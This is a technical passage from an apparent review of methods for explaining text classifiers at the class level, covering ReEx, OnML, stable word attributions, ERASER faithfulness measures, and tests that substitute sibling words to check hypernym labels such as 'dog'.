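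$$\mathrm{GenQ}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{\log p(t)}{\log(1/|O|)}$$

Here $T$ is the set of terms in the explanation, $p(t)$ is the probability that a gene carries term $t$, and $|O|$ is the number of terms in the ontology, about 44,700. A term that applies to one gene in a hundred scores 0.57, one that applies to one gene in ten scores 0.78, and one that applies to every gene scores 1. In WordNet, the explanation "entity" would score highest. GenQ doesn't involve the classifier, so a random set of equally general terms would score just as well.

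The baseline was direct mapping, which uses the genes' ontology terms before any climbing. Ancestry consistently scored above this baseline, Selective staircase did so less consistently, and both left far fewer terms. The baseline should be easy to beat, because ReEx starts from the same terms and moves upward. It is more surprising that Selective staircase sometimes failed to beat it, and that a looser threshold could make it climb further yet lower its GenQ. One possible reason is that GenQ is an average. If two terms that score 0.6 merge into one that scores 0.65, while a third stays at 0.1, the average drops from 0.43 to 0.38 although no term has become more specific. The paper's conclusion that both algorithms outperform generic generalisation is stronger than its description of these results.

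The published example lists five terms for each of two subtypes in a breast dataset. "Protein homodimerization activity" is on both lists, so it doesn't distinguish the subtypes. One list also includes the sense of smell, which is unexpected in breast tissue. This may be one of the fifteen or so roles of a gene that matters for some other reason. If so, including it is a mistake similar to reading "dalmatian" as a person.

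Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues write that an expert can verify such a list within seconds, while a list of gene names might require a search of the literature. This speed helps the reader, but the expert is checking only the list's biological plausibility. The terms are joined by a logical "and", so they look like a rule, but unlike the "possession" rule, they can't be used to classify anything.

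In a later master's thesis, *Razlage modelov strojnega učenja s posploševanjem predznanja*, Stepišnik Perdih (2024) combined feature scores with clustering and a new way of generalising, and asked domain experts about the results. The experts found the generalisations sensible but too general for their needs. The method is newer than ReEx, but one would expect the same problem with ReEx, since it climbs as high as the other classes permit.

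### How OnML forms and scores pairs of words

*Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2020) introduces OnML, which explains individual predictions on text. OnML modifies LIME, which makes altered copies of a document by deciding separately for each word whether to keep it. LIME can give high scores to "smoking" and "weed" in a tweet, but it doesn't connect them.

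OnML uses a small, subject-specific ontology to find connected words. The one for drug abuse has 506 terms, including slang and street names, grouped under concepts such as "Drug", "Abuse Behavior" and "Side Effect", and has 18 directed relations between the concepts. Lai and colleagues built it by clustering words from the dataset and then removing unsuitable concepts by hand.

Two words form an ontology-based tuple if they meet three conditions:

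- Each word belongs to a concept in the ontology.
- The ontology has a direct link from the first word's concept to the second's.
- The words are close together in the same sentence. The limit was 3 for tweets and 10 for complaints.

Lai and colleagues give the example "She knows that smoke causes addiction and headache", which contains the tuples (smoke, addiction) and (smoke, headache). "Addiction" and "headache" don't form a tuple because the ontology has no direct link between side effects and symptoms. The sentence before it is about someone who uses orange juice and doesn't like weed. The distance limit keeps the program from pairing "uses" with "weed", which would reverse the meaning.

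Unlike hypernyms, these tuples link words that play different roles in the same event. The explanation shows the words themselves, so a reader sees "smoking weed" rather than "abuse behaviour" and "drug".

When the program makes its altered copies, it keeps or drops both words of a tuple together and decides about every other word separately. No copy therefore contains "smoking" without "weed" or the reverse, as some do with LIME's own sampling. The program then runs the classifier on the copies and fits LIME's linear model to the results. This measures what the pair contributes, but no longer shows whether only one of the two words affects the classifier. If the classifier responds only to "weed", the pair looks just as important as it would if both words were necessary.

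To rank possible explanations, OnML gives each a score:

$$IC(r) = \bar{c}_r\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x \setminus r)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{c}_r$ is the average weight of the words of explanation $r$ in the linear model, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the text, and $f(x \setminus r)$ is its score after the program deletes those words. The second factor is a direct test on the classifier, which ReEx never makes once it has its SHAP scores. Multiplying the two factors causes a problem, though. If a phrase counts against the predicted class, its average weight is negative, and deleting it raises the classifier's score, so the second factor is negative too. The product is positive, and the phrase looks like support for the prediction.

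For long texts, OnML also begins phrases at the words "not", "no", "illegal", "against" and "without", and extends each phrase to the length with the highest score. A grammar tool called OLLIE adds combinations of subject, verb and object. The program merges all of these in the order of the text, which produces explanations like "a letter in saying loss mitigation application denied for not sending information". This is easier to follow than a list of words. But the researchers chose the negative starting words, which is partly why the method finds bad experiences.

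### Results on tweets and complaints

The first dataset has 9,700 tweets, 3,043 of them about drug abuse. Lai and colleagues trained a linear SVM on TF-IDF weights, and it was right 83.6% of the time. Always answering "not drug abuse" would have been right 68.6% of the time. The second dataset has 13,965 mortgage complaints in 16 categories. The classifier for these was a small neural network that processes words in order, and it was right 53% of the time.

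The OnML paper took 300 drug-abuse tweets and deleted the top explanation from each. For LIME, it deleted the highest-weighted words, matching the number of words in OnML's explanation. The table shows the percentage change in the results after deletion. The score change is the average of $IC$.

| Method | Drop in accuracy | Score change |
|---|---|---|
| OnML | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| OLLIE | 15.5 | 23.5 |
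| LIME | 15.0 | 27.0 |

The drop in accuracy is better evidence than the score change, because OnML uses $IC$ to choose its explanations, which gives it an advantage on that measure. But a ten-point lead over LIME is puzzling for a linear classifier. In a linear model, deleting the $m$ words with the largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as deleting any other $m$ words, apart from small effects of rescaling the weights. Accurate word scores should therefore have done at least as well as pairs. Either LIME's scores were poor on these tweets or the two methods weren't tested under quite the same conditions. The result doesn't show that this classifier responds to pairs rather than to the individual words in them.

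The complaints network could in principle respond to combinations of words. OnML again had the largest score changes when Lai and colleagues deleted one, two or three explanations, although this is the same measure that favours it. Crowd workers also chose OnML's explanations most often in side-by-side comparisons, but their votes measure how plausible the explanations seem to people.

### Faithful scores and an untested label

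ReEx can produce a false label even when its word scores are exact. Suppose one linear bag-of-words classifier gives every dog breed a weight of 1, while another gives "poodle" and "dalmatian" a weight of 1 and every other breed 0, and the documents to be explained mention only those two breeds. In a linear model, a word's SHAP score can be calculated exactly as its weight times the difference between its count and its average count. Every score is therefore the same for both classifiers, and ReEx has the same input and possible labels for each.

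The label "dog" would be right for the first classifier but too general for the second. No improvement to the climbing algorithm could fix this, because the scores contain no information about corgis. To get that information, someone has to run the classifier on a text that mentions one.

OnML's sampling could also work with hypernyms, by treating all the dog words in a document as one unit and keeping or dropping them together. The score would then belong to the group, because it would depend on how the classifier responds to losing the whole group. But the two classifiers would still look identical, since deleting "poodle" and "dalmatian" doesn't test breeds that aren't in the text. Scoring a unit can show that its members in the document matter, but not that the hypernym's other members would too.

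Scoring words first and grouping them afterwards can also give a different number from scoring the group as a unit. Suppose a classifier gives a document a score of 1 if it contains "poodle", "dalmatian" and "leash", and 0 otherwise. With an empty text as the baseline, SHAP gives each word 1/3, so the two dog words together have 2/3. If the dog words count as a single unit, that unit and "leash" get 1/2 each. Both scores are valid, but they measure slightly different things, so a label should come with a note of how its score was computed.

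Ranking words before grouping them, as ReEx does, can lose the five breeds from the earlier pet documents, as selecting by variance could. If all the words have a weight of 1, each breed has an average SHAP score of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in the pet class, while "pet" has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The breeds also add up to 0.5, but each could miss the top ten on its own. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for images, avoids this by adding up the scores in each category of shapes before it selects the top three categories. The same order would suit words and hypernyms, though it wouldn't test the label either.

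More recent work on scoring larger units shows that the choice of units strongly affects the explanation. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares ways of dividing an image into regions and finds that a fixed grid, or grouping by colour and closeness, gives scattered or misaligned explanations. Choosing between "dog" and "animal" as the unit in text is a similar decision. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) explains a BERT classifier for film reviews with concepts instead of words. Adding a concept that correlated with the existing ones lowered the explanation's fidelity, or agreement with the model's predictions, only from 92.6% to 91.9%. However, this result doesn't show how to divide credit between overlapping units like "dog" and "carnivore".

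*TRIPLEX* (Setzu, Monreale and Minervini, 2021) generalises first and then tests the results on the model. It extracts short statements from a text, replaces words in them with WordNet terms, and runs the model on each new version. It keeps only the versions that get the same prediction as the original, and chooses the one furthest from the original wording. In one example, "private investment in the refuse sector" becomes "finance in waste sector".

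This check catches replacements that change the prediction. But a word with no influence on the prediction can be replaced by almost anything, so choosing the most abstract version tends to move the least important words furthest up the hierarchy. The check also tests the word "dog" itself, not the breeds it covers. Setzu and colleagues used hypernyms only for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used synonyms for text classification, so they never tested a label like "dog" on a text classifier.

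## Finding the words the model relies on across a class

Testing whether a label like "dog" fits a classifier requires knowing which words the classifier relies on. Selecting words by within-class variance can miss even the most important one. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained small language models to sort ten-word sentences into two classes that differed only in a name, "John" in every sentence of one class and "James" in every sentence of the other. The models classified every test sentence correctly, and the attributions gave a high score only to the name. A ranking by variance would put "John" last because, like "pet" in the earlier example, it occurs in every text of its class.

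Real classes seldom depend on a single word, so a class explanation has to combine attributions from many documents.

### Averaging over documents and training runs

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues proposed a way to do this for text in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), then refined and evaluated it in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022). Both papers used 38,760 English web texts from CORE, a corpus that sorts texts into eight kinds of writing, such as narrative, opinion, how-to guides and lyrics. The classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual successor to BERT that is now dated.

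The program trains the classifier on a random two thirds of the texts and runs integrated gradients on its predictions for the rest. This produces a score for each of the numbers that represent a word, and the program adds them up. It then scales the scores so that their squares sum to 1 in each document, which keeps one document from dominating the average. If XLM-R has split a word into pieces, the word gets the score of its highest piece. The program keeps the twenty highest-scoring words in each correctly classified document and averages each word's scores for the class:

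$$\bar{s}_{w,c} = \frac{1}{|D_{w,c}|}\sum_{d \in D_{w,c}} s_{w,d,c}$$

Here $s_{w,d,c}$ is the score of word $w$ for class $c$ in document $d$. The set $D_{w,c}$ apparently contains only the documents where the word was in the top twenty, since some words that the program rarely selected have very high averages.

The program repeats this process 100 times, each with a new random split and new random starting weights in the classifier's final layer. A word's selection frequency is the share of runs in which the program selects it. The 2021 version kept words with a selection frequency above 60%, and the 2022 version raised the threshold to 70%. The program also drops words that occur in only a few documents.

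Without the threshold, words that the program rarely selected can top the lists. The ten words with the highest average scores for informational texts included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald", and the program had selected each of the ten in only one or three of the 100 runs. The highest-ranked word to pass the threshold was "abstract", which was selected in 98% of runs but ranked only 45th by average score. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go to rank 22,940 on average. The exact threshold also affects which words are listed. In 2021, "lollies" made the published list for narrative texts with a selection frequency of 66%, so a 70% threshold would have excluded it.

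Selection frequency also depends on how rare a word is. If a word occurs in five documents of a class, there is about a 13% chance that none of them is among the third of the class's documents that a given run explains. If the classifier correctly classifies only half of the class's documents, the program will select the word in about 59% of runs, even if every model ranks it first. The filter can therefore remove a dog breed that matters to every model but occurs in few documents. This may partly explain why no word passed the filter for spoken texts, where the classifier's F1 score averaged only 26% and varied widely between runs.

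### What the stable words look like

Most of the stable words make sense. The how-to list includes "recipe", "ingredients" and "preheat", and the list for online discussions includes "question", "answer" and "forum". The narrative list consists largely of sports leagues and news agencies, such as "bundesliga", "nba" and "reuters".

Rönnqvist and colleagues compared the top 100 words per class with lists from a linear SVM, which they also trained 100 times, and from average TF-IDF weights, which do not use a classifier. All figures are percentages.

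| Source of the words | Unique to one class | Coverage | Drop outside the class | Function words | Proper nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R attributions | 82.6 | 10.1 | 44.3 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| Linear SVM | 91.4 | 10.5 | 39.9 | 15.7 | 6.3 |
| TF-IDF | 29.9 | 10.4 | 43.9 | 15.7 | 1.3 |

Coverage is the average share of a class's 100 words that appear in a text from that class. The next column shows how much lower that share is in texts from other classes. With the XLM-R list, a text contains on average about ten of its own class's words, while a text from another class contains between five and six of them.

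The TF-IDF lists repeat the same common words from class to class, so few of their words are unique to one class. But they do almost as well as the XLM-R lists on the other two measures, even though they were made without a model. These measures therefore can't show whether XLM-R uses the words in its lists. They also slightly favour the XLM-R lists, because Rönnqvist and colleagues used them to choose the method's settings. Evidence that the XLM-R lists are faithful has to come from integrated gradients and the repeated runs.

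About a fifth of the XLM-R words would be lost at the WordNet step, because 8.6% are adjectives and 12.3% are function words, which in the paper include adverbs. With the latest edition of Open English Wordnet, which keeps proper nouns in a separate resource, the loss would be about 35%. The lost words would include much of the narrative list, as well as "how" and "to", two of the best words for how-to guides.

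In one case a hypernym would make a strange cue easier to notice. The list for opinion texts contains "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday", whose lowest common hypernym in Princeton's WordNet is "weekday". Weekdays have no obvious connection with opinions, but the same list contains "blog", "weblog" and "post", so the days probably come from the dates on blog posts. An analyst who saw the label "weekday" would have good reason to check whether the classifier recognises opinions or web page layouts.

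### Variation between documents and variation between runs

Within-class variance measures how much a word varies between documents of the same class, while selection frequency measures how many models use it. "Abstract" varies considerably between informational texts, since many don't contain it, but nearly every model used it. A word can also be spread evenly over the documents but matter to only a few models. The variance procedure favors words that vary, whereas Rönnqvist and colleagues count variation against a word.

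Their runs differ in both the training texts and the random starting weights, so either could make a word unstable. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times on the same 8,000 press articles to tell news from opinion, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the texts, the starting weights of the final layer, and which parts of the network are temporarily switched off during training. They then selected groups of models whose accuracy did not differ significantly. In one group of 100, accuracy ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%.

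To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the model's output among the words. They took two short news texts that the models classified alike and measured how well the word scores of different models correlated. The correlations were between 0.12 and 0.18 for one text and between 0.34 and 0.47 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations. Two texts are too few to give a typical value, but they show that equally accurate models can have very different explanations.

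In one of their examples, for the same correctly classified article, two models gave most weight to punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions such as "et" ("and"), while a third favored nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". This would be a problem for any hypernym explanation, which would have plenty of material from the third model and almost none from the first two. An analyst who happened to train the third would conclude that the classifier looks for political actors.

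Repeating the training avoids this accident, but the result then describes a way of training classifiers rather than any single classifier. Rönnqvist and colleagues say they aim to explain a configuration of model and settings. That suits a linguist who wants to know how opinion texts differ from news. Someone auditing a model that a company uses also needs to know about any words that only this model relies on, and the stability filter would remove them. But an unstable score may be noise from the attribution method. To find out which it is, the auditor has to remove the word from texts and run that model again.

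Simpler classifiers give more consistent explanations. The SVM's top words had an average selection frequency of 92%, compared with 74% for XLM-R, though its F1 score was lower, at 65% compared with 68%. Bogaert and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on nineteen features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its explanations were the same every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

### Separating political topics from habits of speech

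If a classifier does rely on common words, a class explanation can report them separately from the words about the subject. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) tried this on speeches from the Swedish parliament. After removing most references to parties and politicians, they trained a Swedish BERT model to tell whether a speaker belonged to the Moderates or the Social Democrats. The model classified 78.4% of test speeches correctly, and a logistic regression on single words classified 76.9% correctly. Two people who tried 100 speeches got 58% and 56%, so the models must have used something that people overlook.

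Saynova and colleagues ran LIME on 2,000 further speeches and took the ten most important words from each one that the model had classified correctly. The sign of a word's score determined which party's list it went to. After they dropped words found in only one or two speeches, the lists had 1,456 words for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats, far too many to read. They sorted them in two ways. The first divides a word's total LIME score by how often it occurs:

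$$h_j = \frac{1}{m_j}\sum_i W_{ij}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in speech $i$ and $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the speeches. The Moderates' list then begins with the Swedish words for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and ends with "as" and two forms of "one".

Ranking words by their average score shows little about how much the model depends on each word overall. Suppose "as" occurs 10,000 times with scores that add up to 50, while "poverty alleviation" occurs four times with scores that add up to 1. Their averages are 0.005 and 0.25, although "as" contributed fifty times as much in total. Adding up scores favours common words, while averaging them favours rare ones, such as "lollies" in the XLM-R lists. Both measures are valid, but a reader who sees only the top of the averaged list will overestimate how much the model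 relies on policy words.

The second way of sorting does not use the LIME scores. It takes each word's representation from a separate language model and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the words on a party's list differ most. Political terms such as "expenditure area", "unemployment insurance" and "tax increases" are at one end of this direction. The other end of the Moderates' list has "beautiful" and "classic", so this method separates political vocabulary from general vocabulary, not content words from function words.

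Saynova and colleagues added up the positions of the ten words in each speech's explanation. The total fell on the political side for only 211 of the 2,000 speeches. The model classified 88% of those correctly, compared with 79% of the remaining 1,789, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, because the technique places zero at the average of the word list, but the result suggests that the model often had no clear political terms to rely on. They warn that such speech patterns may come from a few frequent speakers and not from the party.

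Some words also appear on both parties' lists. "Budget bill" is near the top of each, presumably because they mention it in different contexts. Replacing it with a hypernym would keep the overlap and could add more. Saynova and colleagues instead print the passages around each word, which show, for example, Social Democrats using "labour market policy" when they call for new measures.

### Function words in a network's decisions

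Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, trained a small neural network to sort newsgroup messages into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. Like many researchers, they first deleted stop words, a standard list of very common words. Function words still appeared in the explanation of the network, evidently because the list did not contain "just", "probably" or "don", which is what remained of "don't" after their software split it. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, traces the habit of deleting stop words to search systems of the 1950s, where it made indexes 30 to 50% smaller, and notes that it had nothing to do with predictive accuracy.

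For each word in a message, they calculated whether a slightly higher weight would raise or lower the score of the predicted class, and recorded 1 or −1. Absent words got 0. They then had Ripper, the rule learner that Scott and Matwin used, reproduce the network's predictions from these values. The first rule for electronics is:

> just = −1 and use = 1 → electronics

One rule covers 24 messages, all of which the network assigned to electronics. In these messages, "just" counts against electronics and "use" counts for it. Another rule combines "don" and "just", which both count against medicine, and in a third, "probably" counts against space. Sushil and colleagues conclude that function words are often important to the network.

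The rules show the direction of a word's effect but not its size, since tiny and huge effects alike become 1 or −1. The rules for "don" and "probably" also cover only four and three messages, respectively. The values given to Ripper depend on which class the network predicted, so they partly reveal the prediction that the rules have to reproduce. This inflates the rules' agreement with the network, an F1 score of 0.80, as does choosing the best of many runs. Still, the network almost certainly responded to "just", which a list of topics would not show.

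WordNet would not help with these words, since it leaves out most function words and has no hypernyms for adverbs such as "probably". In *Adverbs Revisited*, Lee and Camboim de Sá (2025) propose grouping adverbs by function, and two trained annotators agreed substantially on the groups. "Probably" would likely belong with "presumably" and "unfortunately", which express a speaker's attitude. A class explanation could use that group as a label, although it isn't a hypernym.

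A program that looks up every word may also give a function word an absurd label. Open English Wordnet defines "don" as a university teacher, the head of a crime family, or the act of putting on clothes, so the "don" of "don't" could enter the explanation as a kind of person. Pedersen's *A WordNet Stop List* gives thirteen such words, including "at", which WordNet lists as the chemical element astatine and a Laotian unit of money. The list also includes "or", which was one of the SVM's best words for informational texts.

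The issue persists in newer models. *DocXEval* (2026) tested models that read scanned documents and found that stop words dominated the highest attributions in every dataset. The paper suggests that this is largely because stop words are so frequent, which also affects totals of LIME scores. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) suggests another possible cause. In two newer relatives of BERT, the later layers' representations of function words are almost as informative about a document's topic as those of nouns, because they have absorbed information from the surrounding words. If an attribution method uses those layers, a high score for "the" in a document about pets may reflect a nearby word such as "poodle".

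### Classes marked by a missing word

In a second experiment with the artificial sentences, Loncour and colleagues kept "John" in the first class but replaced "James" with a random word in the second. The models can still classify every sentence correctly, but the only evidence for the second class is the absence of "John". Layer-wise relevance propagation can't show this, because it divides the score among the words that are present.

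Loncour and colleagues trained 200 models and kept 100 of equal accuracy. They measured how stable the explanations were by comparing each model's scores with the average of the others:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}\Bigl(e_i,\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j\Bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of word scores from model $i$, and $m$ is the number of models. In the first experiment the result was close to 1. For the class without "John" it fell to around 0.7, while random scores would give about 0. An average of 99 models is much less noisy than any one of them, so 0.7 overstates how well individual models agree. If all pairs of models agree equally well, two individual models correlate at only about 0.5.

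Even so, the models agreed to some extent on which words mattered, although none of the words did. The highest scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word. Stability therefore can't prove that an explanation is faithful, because many models can make the same error.

On real texts, Loncour and colleagues again found that stability differed between news and opinion articles. It differed even more between tasks, and was apparently higher when the task was to tell astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, which have more distinctive vocabularies. Loncour and colleagues did not test whether missing words caused the difference between news and opinion.

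A rule can easily require that certain words be absent or rare. Scott and Matwin's rule assigned a message to the history newsgroup when it had few words for possessions. One of the rules in Sushil and colleagues' paper assigns a message to electronics if it contains "used" but none of eight other words, including "medication" and "key". It is right for 36 of the 43 messages it covers. The absence of "medication" rules out medicine and the absence of "key" rules out cryptography, so the network recognises electronics partly by elimination. A list of words typical of electronics would leave this out, even with well-chosen hypernyms.

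Some attribution methods can score absent words, but a list made from their scores may confuse readers. Suppose a linear bag-of-words model gives "John" a weight of −1 for the second class, and half of all sentences contain the name. In a sentence without it, the SHAP score of "John" for the second class is −1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5. "John" would top the list for a class in which it never occurs. The score is correct, but the word would need to be marked as absent, as would any hypernym that replaced it.

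## Testing whether the classifier uses the whole word class

The usual tests of faithfulness delete either the words an explanation names or all the other words in a document. Like ReEx's scores, these tests can't show how the classifier treats breeds that no document mentions, so checking whether a label like "dog" holds for the whole word class requires adding new words to the documents.

### Deleting the named words or everything else

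DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that researchers still use. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words picked out by the explanation. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words, and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model sees only those words. A high comprehensiveness score means that the prediction depended on the words. For sufficiency, confusingly, a low score is better, because it means that the words alone support the prediction almost as well as the whole text does. If a text scores 0.9, falls to 0.3 without the words, and gets 0.8 on the words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1.

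Many attribution methods score every word rather than selecting a set of words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They do the same with random scores. The table shows some of their results for classifiers built on BERT. Attention scores are the weights a network uses when it combines information from different words.

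| Word scores | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Fact checking, comprehensiveness | Fact checking, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

For fact checking, attention did no better than random scores, which also reached a sufficiency of 0.122. On the film reviews, attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but LIME found words that the model depended on more. The models are old, but the reviews are a clear case in which the most plausible method was not the most faithful.

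To apply these measures to a hypernym, one can let $r$ be all the words in a document that WordNet places under it, and average over the documents of the class. The problem is that a broader hypernym always removes at least as many words. In "the poodle chewed the leash", "dog" removes one noun, "whole" removes two, and "entity" removes every noun in any text. If the classifier only adds up evidence in favour of the class, comprehensiveness can never fall as the hypernym gets broader.

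### A false label with perfect scores

In an invented example, a classifier gives the pet class a probability of 0.9 if a text contains "poodle" or "dalmatian", and 0.1 otherwise. Every document it assigns to the class mentions one of these breeds and no other dog, and the explanation is "dog".

One document reads "My poodle slept by the door." Removing "poodle" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8, the highest value this classifier allows. The word "poodle" alone still scores 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, also the best possible value here. Every other document gives the same results, so the label passes on both measures.

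The next step is to put eight other kinds of dog in the same sentence, one at a time: poodle, dalmatian, corgi, pug, beagle, whippet, spitz and basenji. Only "poodle" and "dalmatian" bring the score to 0.9, so the label holds for two of the eight kinds, or 25%.

Removing words can't detect this over-generalisation, because the classifier is never run on text containing "corgi". Testing more documents would help only if some of them mentioned other breeds. Swapping in other hyponyms from WordNet does detect it.

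Even 25% is too high, because it counts "poodle" and "dalmatian", the words that produced the label. It is fairer to count only the six new words, none of which worked. Six is also a small sample. If an analyst picks six breeds at random and all of them fail, up to about 39% of the remaining breeds could still work, at the 95% confidence level. With thirty failures in a row, that limit drops to about 10%.

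The percentage also depends on whether one counts each word in the class once or counts every time it appears in real documents. WordNet lists many dog breeds that people rarely write about. A classifier that responded only to "dog", "puppy" and the five most popular breeds would miss most of WordNet's list, but it might still respond to nine out of ten mentions of dogs in real documents. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier would want both figures.

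### Choosing the sentence

The surrounding text also affects the result. If a sentence already contains "vet" and "leash", the classifier might predict the class whichever breed is inserted, because the other words are enough. In a bare sentence, it might not predict the class for any breed, because it needs "poodle" and "leash" together. Real documents from the class are better than one invented sentence if the analyst replaces all the dog words in them and checks that the prediction changes when an unrelated noun is used instead.

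A fine-tuned language model will often respond partially to a new breed, so a plain pass or fail throws information away. One can measure instead how much of the original word's effect the new word has:

$$\text{transfer}(k) = \frac{s(x_k) - s(x_u)}{s(x_w) - s(x_u)}$$

Here $s$ is the score for the class, $x_w$ is the original document, $x_k$ is the document with another kind of dog in place of the original word, and $x_u$ has an unrelated noun there. If the document scores 0.9 with "poodle", 0.7 with "beagle" and 0.1 with "visitor", the transfer to "beagle" is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The formula is only useful if the original word had a clear effect on the score, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

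Some words on WordNet's list are ambiguous. "Boxer" can mean a breed of dog or an athlete, so "my boxer slept by the door" is a poor test. The analyst should leave such words out, or write sentences in which only one meaning makes sense.

Rewording a sentence can change its score by itself. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tests labels for parts of a language model, accounts for this by comparing each result with a reference value from other versions of the same sentence. A similar check here is to reword the sentence but keep "poodle". If that lowers the score as much as replacing "poodle" with "corgi" does, the drop with "corgi" is weak evidence against the label.

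### Siblings, random words and random networks

A classifier that responds to all eight dog words isn't necessarily detecting dogs. The table compares four invented classifiers on the same sentence. The siblings are words whose hypernym is also a hypernym of "dog", such as "wolf" and "fox" under "canine", or "domestic cat" under "domestic animal".

| The classifier responds to | Deleting the dog word | Dogs, of 8 | Siblings, of 8 | Unrelated nouns, of 8 |
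|---|---|---|---|---|
| "poodle" or "dalmatian" | changes the prediction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| any dog | changes the prediction | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| any animal | changes the prediction | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| any noun after "my" | changes the prediction | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All four pass the deletion test, but "dog" describes only one of them correctly. The siblings show that the label is too narrow for the classifier that responds to any animal, and the unrelated nouns show that it is wrong for the one that responds to any noun after "my". A sufficiency test would also detect the problem with this last classifier, because "poodle" on its own doesn't follow "my".

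*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) uses siblings in this way to label neurons in image networks. Suppose a neuron responds to golden retrievers and the proposed label is "pembroke", a kind of corgi. The comparison has to include other dog breeds to show that the label is wrong. Comparing dogs with other animals isn't enough, since golden retrievers and pembrokes are both dogs.

Siblings can also help to choose the label. An analyst could start from "dog", test it on new breeds, and move up to "canine" or "domestic animal" only if the classifier also responds to the siblings of "dog" under the broader term. Unlike the lowest common hypernym and ReEx's rule, this procedure would stop generalizing when the classifier stops responding.

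The unrelated nouns should be about as common as the dog words, since a classifier might react similarly to any rare word. The deletion test also needs a control group, with the same number of words, similar frequencies and the same parts of speech. This control also reduces the advantage of vague labels such as "entity", because although deleting every word under "entity" will ruin most predictions, deleting an equal number of other words will too.

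In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned a relative of BERT on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about people's warmth and competence, and the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. As a control, they shuffled the word pairs that defined warmth and competence, and sufficiency got worse in the same way, so any penalty of that form would apparently have had this effect. Without the control, the result might have suggested that stereotypes had played a part in the explanations.

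The remaining control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. Any list of nouns has hypernyms, so the procedure will produce labels even for a network that has learned nothing, and some may sound sensible. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites several similar cases from other methods. Simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network did so accurately even from randomised representations. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into features that people can label, did no better on some measures than random versions of themselves.

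With a fine-tuned language model, randomising only the final layer is also worthwhile. This keeps what the model learned about words before fine-tuning and discards most of what it learned about the classes. If all the breeds still get similar scores, the similarity comes from that earlier training and is only weak evidence of what the classifier learned about the class.

### Texts that nobody would write

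Deleting "poodle" from the example leaves "My slept by the door." The score might fall because the poodle is gone, or because the sentence no longer makes sense. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an imaginary classifier that recognises the sentiment of any natural text but gives the opposite answer if there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" flips the prediction, so an explanation would rate "was" as very important, even though the flaw would never affect predictions on natural text.

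To measure how unusual such texts are for BERT, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two altered versions of each. They removed a random sentence from one version and the same number of random words from the other. They then compared BERT's representations of the altered and original texts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. The distance was 8.6 for the texts with words removed, about twice the 4.1 for those with a sentence removed, though the units have no meaning of their own.

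In a second experiment, Rychener and colleagues removed only five words or one sentence, and trained a program to tell altered texts from originals using the language model's representations. Guessing would be right half the time. Across four language models and four kinds of text, the program was right 78–92% of the time when words were missing and 56–76% when a sentence was missing. Missing words were easier to detect even though five words is a smaller change than a sentence, which averages 27 words in the Wikipedia passages. For missing sentences, accuracy reached 70% only with one model, RoBERTa.

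These results show that the language models represent the altered texts differently, but not how often this causes a classifier to give a wrong answer. Rychener and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a benchmark in which the task is to find the sentence that contains the answer to a question. With ten altered texts per document, their method of removing sentences scored 89% on one measure, compared with 38% for LIME, which removes words. But the benchmark suits their method because it asks for sentences, and LIME reached 58% with a hundred altered texts.

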